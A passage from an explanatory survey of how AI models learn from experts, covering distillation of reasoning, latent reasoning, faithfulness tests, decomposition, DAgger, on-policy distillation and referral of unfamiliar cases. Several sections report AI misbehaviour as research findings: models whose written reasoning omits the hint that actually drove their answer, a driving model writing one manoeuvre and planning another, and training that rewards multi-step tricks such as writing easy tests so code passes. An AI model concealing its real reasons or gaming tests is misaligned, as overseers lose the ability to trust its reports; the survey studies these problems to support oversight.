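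$$-\log P(y,\, z_{s+1}, \ldots, z_m \mid x)$$

where *x* is the problem, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the symbols of the working and *y* is the answer. When *s* reaches *m*, the model has to produce the answer at once. Any intermediate results must then be in its *hidden states*, the numbers that a network computes internally between reading and writing.

| Model and task | Writes its steps | Steps removed gradually | Trained without steps |
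|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, nine-digit multiplication | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, school maths | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B, school maths | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, school maths | 74% | 31% | 28% |

In multiplication, GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, kept nearly all its accuracy when it stopped writing its steps, and it answered 11 times as fast. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, which trains one network to predict the hidden states of another that writes steps. With that method, the same model reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit multiplication.

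Removing the steps hurt accuracy more on school maths, where Phi-3 lost almost all the benefit they had given. Training was also unstable. Of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random starting point, one solved the task and the other failed. GPT-2 Small could not learn to multiply eleven-digit numbers without writing out any steps, but a version that still wrote some of them was over 70% accurate at four times the usual speed.

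Deng and colleagues tested each multiplication model on numbers of the same length as in training, and took all the school problems from one collection. Multiplication uses the same procedure for every pair of numbers, so we can't infer from near-perfect accuracy how a model would handle a procedure that sometimes has to change. A model that answers immediately may also struggle with harder cases, because it has a fixed amount of computation before its first word, whereas a model that writes its steps can write more of them when a case needs it.

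#### Keeping only the consistent answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta tried a wider range of tasks in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). The title uses psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1). According to a Chinese summary on Chaitin's site, a model answers each unlabelled question several times by a slow method. If its answers agree well enough, the question and final answer go into a training set, and the model learns to give that answer without the intermediate steps.

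Distillation worked for ignoring biased opinions and irrelevant information, for some reasoning tasks in which the slow method first clarifies the question, and for detailed grading of other models' answers. The distilled model sometimes did better than the slow method. Distillation failed on complex maths that needs a chain of thought.

The consistency filter could be a problem for rare cases. A model is likely to answer them inconsistently, so the filter would tend to remove them from the training set. But if the model recommends iron to a woman with haemochromatosis every time, the case passes the filter and training makes the mistake automatic.

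Yu and colleagues expect future systems to reserve slow reasoning for tasks they can't yet do well. People divide their attention in much the same way, and this approach would suit expert work if a model could identify the routine cases.

### Steps in hidden states

A model can also take several steps without writing any of them down. It produces a series of hidden states where the written steps would have been, and uses them to work out its answer. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compared ways of training models to do this:

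| Training | School maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no intermediate steps | 18.7% | 78.6% |
| Hidden steps, trained on answers only | 18.3% | 78.6% |
| Hidden steps that gradually replace written ones | 31.2% | 97.4% |
| Written steps | 43.1% | 80.8% |

Room for hidden steps did not help when the model trained only on answers. The training signal reached mainly the first hidden step, and the model hardly learned to use the later ones. Replacing the written steps of an expert solution with hidden steps, one at a time, gave the model something to learn at each hidden step. In the logic puzzles, this worked better than writing the steps out. *SIM-CoT* (2025) likewise reports that supervising each hidden step makes training more stable.

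Chen and colleagues got better results by adding a second network that had to reconstruct each written step from the hidden steps. With two hidden states for each step, accuracy in school maths rose to 39.1%. If a network can turn hidden steps back into text, a person could in principle review them.

But the same requirement did not improve the model trained only on answers, which stayed at 18.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that this model stored enough information in its hidden states for the second network but did not use it to work out the answer. A reviewer who decoded those states might read sensible steps that played no part in the result.

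These experiments used small models. To see whether the findings held more generally, the researchers repeated the comparison between answer-only training and training with written steps on a larger model and on the logic puzzles. They didn't test on a kind of case left out of training, so, as with multiplication, the effect on unfamiliar cases is unknown.

### Better answers without the procedure

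A model can also improve while losing sight of a procedure. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) studied scientific programming with two open models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. The researchers compared the smaller model's successful and failed programs and had another model write procedures for avoiding its common mistakes, such as mismatched tables of numbers. They then tested both models on 80 problems, with and without the procedures in the prompt. The larger model solved 17 problems with them and 12 without, while the smaller one solved 7 either way.

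The smaller model apparently could not turn general advice into a working program. So the researchers had the larger model write solutions with the procedures in view, and trained the smaller one on the finished programs alone. A second copy trained on solutions that the larger model had written without the procedures:

| Smaller model, with no procedure in the prompt | All 80 problems | The 30 held-out problems |
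|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 solved | 1 solved |
| Trained on ordinary solutions | 11 solved | 2 solved |
| Trained on solutions written with procedures | 16 solved | 3 solved |

Most of the improvement was on problems that the researchers had used for training or for choosing between versions. The procedures added one solution on the held-out problems, where the trained model got a slightly smaller share of the individual steps right than before any training (27.9%, down from 29.3%). The procedures may well have helped, but 30 problems are too few to establish that.

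Showing the procedures to the trained model again made it worse. The researchers suggest that it had already learned to go straight from problem to program, so the extra instructions got in the way. Editing a written procedure to fix a mistake could therefore fail to help a model trained like this one, which would need new example solutions instead.

### Written steps that do not determine the answer

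A model may also keep writing its steps but stop using them to reach its answer. A reasoning trace is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A faithful trace may therefore include the mistake that led to a wrong answer. If the model did not rely on the steps it wrote, the trace is unfaithful even if the argument is flawless.

Researchers can't read off a model's real reasons, so they change something and see what happens. They may cut the trace short, insert a mistake or replace it with meaningless filler, and then have the model answer from the altered version. If *a*(*x*, *z*) is the answer to question *x* after trace *z*, and *z*′ is the altered trace, they measure

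$$P\big[a(x, z') \neq a(x, z)\big]$$

A value near zero suggests that the trace has little influence on the answer, though a model that corrects an inserted mistake could also produce a low value. A high value doesn't prove that the trace is faithful, because an answer can depend on a trace that leaves out the most important reason.

Another test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model's trace mentions it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this with multiple-choice questions, for instance by saying which answer a professor favoured. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Further training on results made the traces more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

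Newer models may be more forthcoming, but those in the driving study still often wrote one manoeuvre and planned another.

In a rare case, the reason left out of the written reasoning is often the one that matters. Suppose a model recommends iron because the woman's question resembles thousands of others, then writes a careful review of two trials. If a specialist corrected the review, that would not change how the model arrived at its advice.

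### Keeping the parts separate

Reppert and colleagues point out that the surest way to make a written step affect what follows is to give the next part of the system only that step to work from.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). Their model divided a question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate context, and combined the answers. On tests like those above, this reasoning was considerably more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought. Its final answers were somewhat less accurate than those from chain of thought, but more accurate than those given directly.

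Answering each sub-question in a separate context keeps out a misleading hint in the original question, but it can also leave out a fact needed for a step, as in the robot tasks. The person or model writing the sub-questions has to recognise that the woman's haemochromatosis is relevant and include it.

#### Improving one step at a time

Separate parts have to perform well, or their owner will be tempted to train the whole system on results. Reppert and colleagues call their method for improving them *iterated decomposition*:

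1. Divide the task into a few steps that a language model can carry out.
2. Run them on examples for which experts have supplied the right answers.
3. Score the final answers.
4. For each failure, inspect what every step received and produced, and find the one that went wrong.
5. Improve that step, for example by dividing it further or giving it more context, then test again.

This uses the final score as well, but a person decides what to change, so each step keeps its role.

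The first version of their system picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answered from it alone. When asked how well participants had kept to a treatment, it often answered that the paper didn't mention this when it did. All 51 such errors came from picking the wrong paragraph. But when the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, accuracy was still only 77%, so the answering step needed improvement too. They let the system pick several paragraphs and gave it examples of experts' answers, so that it included figures as well as a general verdict.

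| Task | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a trial (20 trials) | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each experiment | 55% | 86% |
| Say how well each group kept to its treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

For the last task, the researchers reused the method they had developed on medical papers, changing only the examples. The method improved accuracy about as much in the new field, which is encouraging, but the test questions were typical of that field.

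The starting point was weak, and the gain in describing placebos amounts to eight trials. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was 94% accurate at deciding whether a trial had used a placebo, four points below the final decomposition. The search scored only 10% at describing the placebo, far below the decomposition.

Step 4 helps with rare cases once somebody has found a failure. If the system gave the woman with haemochromatosis the wrong advice, a developer could see that the step comparing her with the trial participants had gone wrong, and fix it without changing the other steps. But the method can only fix failures that turn up in the examples, so it will miss mistakes on any kind of case that nobody included.

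Decompositions of this sort can make hundreds of calls to a model. Reppert and colleagues therefore list distillation among the ways to make them affordable, but distillation could bring back the problem they set out to avoid. Ought's answer is to distil each module separately, which removes the reasoning inside each module but still lets people read what passes between modules.

### Rewarding each step without its consequences

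When one model does the whole task, developers can reward it for actions that match its written steps, as NVIDIA did with its driving model. The match may not hold in unfamiliar cases. The reward also doesn't ensure that the model's reasons are good, since a model could earn it by choosing an action first and then writing an explanation to fit.

Process reward models grade the steps themselves, but developers may still let a step earn credit for what happens later. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method in 2025. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for step *t* of a task with *H* steps includes all the later rewards, while MONA counts only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval *a*ₜ:

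$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{k=t}^{H} r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

The overseer looks ahead when judging whether a step is a good idea, but the model receives no further credit if the step later leads to a good result.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes. If its programs pass easy tests 90% of the time and thorough tests 50% of the time, ordinary training favours easy tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns only the overseer's approval, so training favours thorough tests as long as the overseer prefers them. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training led to multi-step tricks of this kind and that MONA prevented them, even when the overseer could not have detected them.

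This also removes one cause of drift, because a screening step that calls studies "similar" gets no credit for users liking the final answer. However, MONA doesn't make the reasoning within each step readable. A model could reason at length in hidden states before each proposal, and it may learn to write proposals that look better to the overseer than they are.

MONA also reduces performance when a model could have discovered, by trial and error, an effective method that its overseer would not have expected to work. Ordinary training might eventually teach a model that testing a tired patient's blood before searching the literature leads to better results. With MONA, the model learns this only if the overseer already thinks the test is worthwhile.

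## Asking the expert when a case is unfamiliar

A model's mistakes can take it into situations that the expert never demonstrated. Developers can let the model make those mistakes and then ask the expert what she would have done. They can also have the model hand a case over to an expert during use, provided it can detect when it needs help.

### Labelling the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues developed the standard method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

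1. The expert performs the task, and the model trains on the record.
2. The model performs the task.
3. The expert labels each situation the model reached with the action she would have taken there.
4. The developers add these labels to all the earlier examples and train the model again.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the version that does best in validation.

The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A model trained only on a human player's laps kept falling off, however many laps it trained on, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the model almost never fell off after five rounds of labelling and never did after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Models trained only on its play got stuck against obstacles, and DAgger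 taught them to get free. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, from 83.6% to 85.5% accuracy, because a wrong guess at one letter has little effect on the next.

Suppose again that an expert who took over after any mistake could limit the damage to *u*. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uH*, DAgger finds a policy whose shortfall is at most about *u*ε*H* plus a constant, where ε is the lowest error rate any single policy available to the model could achieve on the situations collected. The proof requires the penalty to be strongly convex, which it generally isn't for neural networks.

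DAgger repairs mistakes that lead the model into new situations. If a poor search query produces an odd list of papers, the expert can show the model how to recover. But the model's mistakes don't cause a patient's haemochromatosis, so the expert never labels such a case unless one turns up during the practice rounds. Rajaraman and colleagues give the same reason why consulting the expert during practice brings no improvement in the worst case. The learner has no information about what the expert would do, or what any action would lead to, in a state the learner never visited.

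An expert who knows more than the model can also give unhelpful labels. Song and colleagues point out that imitating an expert who has extra information fails to teach actions whose only purpose is to gather information. For example, a specialist who labels consultations with the patient's full record open already knows the patient's iron stores, so she will never choose "order a blood test" as the label. To teach the model when to order one, she would have to label each case using only what the model knew at the time.

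### A teacher that scores the student's own text

An expert can't label every word a language model writes, so developers usually replace her with a stronger model. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes its own answer, and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each word at that point. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

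where π is the student and π with the subscript *T* is the teacher. If the student gave a word a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the penalty for that word is log 10, or about 2.3.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which names DAgger as an inspiration, describes a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the puzzle as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised words most heavily when they began a wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from what came before.

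On-policy distillation takes relatively little computation if a good teacher already exists. Thinking Machines quote figures from Qwen3's developers for AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition. A student that had copied fixed examples scored 55.0%. From there, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In their own replication, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a similar student from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 problems. They estimated that copying fixed examples would have needed around two million problems to do the same.

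Like DAgger, the method depends on the teacher giving good advice in situations the teacher would not have got into itself. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite evidence that a teacher is less likely to reach the right answer when it has to continue a longer passage of student text. They also note that when the teacher scores only the words the student chose, a penalty does not show what the student should have written. If the student never suggests measuring a patient's iron stores, the scores never reward that suggestion, however highly the teacher would rate it. Comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible next word reduces this problem but takes more computation.

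A higher-scoring teacher doesn't always improve the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had improved at maths through reinforcement learning and distilled its earlier version into it. The model lost all it had gained. It lost just as much when the teacher was a larger model from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student. Li and colleagues conclude that the student adopts the teacher's way of thinking, whether or not that is an improvement.

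### Results on unfamiliar problems

On-policy distillation seems to prepare a model for unfamiliar questions better than copying fixed answers does. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher is the same model with extra information. When the researchers taught models new facts, this variant reached 89% accuracy, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. On questions unlike those in training, it was almost always right, while fine-tuning did badly. *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that rank search results.

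However, a student can do worse on unfamiliar problems than it did before training. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths, using teachers that were specialised versions of the same model. On familiar kinds of problem, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.6 percentage points below the original model, and the teachers scored 11.4 points below it.

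Some of that loss follows from how the researchers sorted the tests. They counted a test as familiar only if every specialised teacher kept more than 97% of the starting model's score on it, so on each of the other tests at least one teacher had lost 3% or more of that score. Two further experiments are more convincing. In one, the teacher was the larger Qwen3-32B, which was better than the students at competition problems, but the students still ended up 3 points below the starting model. In the other, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on made-up arithmetic problems. The student gained 93% to 96% of its teacher's improvement on problems the same length as those used in distillation, but only 76% to 86% on longer ones.

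New combinations of skills were difficult too. One student improved on separate tests of programming and of reading long documents, but its score on programming tasks with long documents stayed at 44%, well below both its teachers' scores.

Broader examples helped a great deal. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the school arithmetic with a wider range of problems and kept the larger teacher, the student beat the starting model on all five tests. This is encouraging for developers who know what kinds of case to add. In a small trial with a much larger student, the losses on unfamiliar problems were still not minor, so using a bigger student may not be enough to prevent them.

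### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

DAgger and on-policy distillation both end before the model is deployed. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that can keep asking the expert as long as it runs. They had in mind tasks that can't be restarted, such as handling a company's clients by email, where a lost client may never come back.

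The imitator gives a weight to each of many possible models of the expert. A model gains weight when it assigned a high probability to what the expert did. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the weights are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, it keeps the first two models when α = 0.1 and all three when α = 0.01.

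For each action *a*, it then takes the lowest probability that any remaining model *m* assigns, and it asks the expert with the probability left over:

$$P(\text{take } a) = \min_m\, m(a), \qquad P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a \min_m\, m(a)$$

Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and action B the remainder. The lowest values are 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, so the imitator takes A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.1, and asks the expert with probability 0.3. If all three models gave A 0.8 and B 0.2, the imitator would never ask, because the models' probabilities would be the same even though the expert's own choices would still vary.

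This rule has an advantage in rare cases. One model of the expert might recommend iron to every tired woman whose iron is low, while another makes an exception for haemochromatosis. Both predict the same advice for ordinary patients, so ordinary examples don't change their relative weights. When a woman first mentions haemochromatosis, the models disagree and the imitator is likely to ask the expert. A neural network trained in the usual way instead ends up with a single rule, as the maze network did when it learned to fill in dead ends.

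Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of her taste. Over 32,768 time steps, which would include about 12,300 requests, it asked her an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of requests. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

#### The guarantee and its assumptions

The main theorem concerns events that would be very unlikely if the expert made every decision. Let *P* with the subscript "expert" be the probability of such an event over *t* decisions. As long as the true model of the expert stays among those the imitator keeps, and leaving out a smaller correction, the probability of the same event under the imitator is at most

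$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log \dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_{\text{expert}}}\right)^3}, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where |*A*| is the number of possible actions and *w* is the weight that the true model had at the start. The chance that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α/*w*. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator asks less and less often.

Unusually, the theorem doesn't require any limit on how bad the event is. But its bound is far too weak to be reassuring in practice. Suppose there are two actions and 100 decisions, the true model starts with half of all the weight, and α is 0.005, which gives the true model at least a 99% chance of always staying under consideration. The bound then falls below 1 only for events that the expert would cause with probability below about 10⁻⁹²⁰⁰. The theorem is best read as showing that an imitator of this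 kind can exist.

It also assumes that the models considered include a correct model of the expert. If the expert makes an exception for haemochromatosis and none of the models does, the models may all predict iron, and the imitator won't ask. Cohen and colleagues accept that this assumption is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice on setting α. They also assume that people react to an action the same way whether the expert or the imitator chose it.

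### Deciding when to refer a case

Developers cannot run half a million versions of a large language model, so they use methods that take less compute to identify cases that need an expert. The simplest is to have the model output a confidence score and refer the case to an expert if the score is low.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether stated confidence survives on-policy distillation. In their experiments, the teacher was the same model with access to extra material such as a worked solution. It was therefore almost certain of its answers, and the student learned to express the same certainty without having the solution. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on tasks that involve software tools:

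| Training | Average confidence | Accuracy | Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 97.1% | 64.7% | 39.6% |
| Distillation | 99.6% | 67.6% | 8.5% |
| Distillation with corrected confidence | 69.9% | 70.6% | 55.5% |

After ordinary distillation, nearly every answer had the same confidence, so no confidence threshold could separate the mistakes from the correct answers. If confidence is unrelated to errors, referring 5% of cases to the expert catches about 5% of the errors.

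In Zhang and colleagues' figures, confidence rose after distillation in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two narrowed every time. These results don't quite support their claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse. The ranking of answers didn't always get worse either, as another model became better at giving right answers higher confidence on the same tasks.

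To correct this, the researchers have the student attempt each problem several times during training and use the share of attempts that succeed as its target confidence. This worked well on familiar tasks. But when they trained a model on tool use and tested it on chemistry, its stated confidence was still off by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 60 without the correction. Confidence was least reliable on the unfamiliar subject, where it would matter most for deciding when to ask the expert. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews the field and finds no study of whether a distilled agent can use its own earlier actions to judge its chance of completing a long task.

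#### Disagreement and unfamiliar input

Another sign that a case is unfamiliar is disagreement between several models, or between several attempts by one model. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which robots became more robust when they handed control to the demonstrator whenever a group of imitators disagreed enough. In a related design, the imitator starts querying the expert when its estimated error rises above one threshold and stops only when the estimate falls below a lower one. The expert answers more queries in total but is interrupted less often.

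Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and others compared the errors of hundreds of language models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Suppose a second model is wrong on half of the cases that the first gets wrong. If it gives the same answer as the first in 60% of those, comparing the two misses 30% of the first model's errors. Comparing repeated attempts by one model can miss even more errors, since the models that Kim and colleagues tested on medical questions tended to repeat their mistakes. Disagreement can also be harmless. Song and Zheng describe a study in which the teacher sometimes made the outcome worse by intervening where disagreement was high.

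A developer can also train a detector to recognise input unlike the training examples, but such detectors can fail badly. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles could give a higher probability to photographs of house numbers, which they had never been trained on, than to photographs of animals and vehicles. The question from the woman with haemochromatosis is harder to detect than a house number, because it differs from thousands of ordinary questions by a single word, or by nothing if she doesn't know about her condition.

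It therefore makes sense to refer some cases at random as well. If a kind of case comes up once in a thousand, a random 1% of 100,000 cases has about a 63% chance of including at least one. Random referral protects individual patients poorly, since it misses 99% of the errors, but it could let an expert discover an exception that the model handled with complete confidence.

### Whether experts keep their skill

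Referring unfamiliar cases to an expert works only if the expert is still good at the task. If a model handles all the routine cases, experts get less practice at them and may lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for highlighting possible growths. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software arrived, they used it in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

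Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, so something else could have changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 when those with the software are included, and that tired or hurried doctors find less. Even with the software, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it. Since such software usually raises detection, this suggests that workload or the mix of patients played some part. Three months is also too short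 to show whether the decline would continue or the doctors would recover with practice.

These doctors still saw every patient, so the study does not directly test what happens to experts who see only referrals. Such experts might keep their judgement in difficult cases through constant practice, and might even be more alert. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed fewer cancers when half the scans contained one than when about 1% did. But experts who see only referrals would get less practice at noticing that an apparently routine case is unusual, a skill that is needed when a model fails to refer such a case.

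Sending experts a random share of ordinary cases, without the model's advice, would give them some of that practice. It would also let a hospital track their accuracy and notice a decline before it mattered. Trainees need many more such cases than established experts, because they have not yet built up the experience that a referral system relies on.
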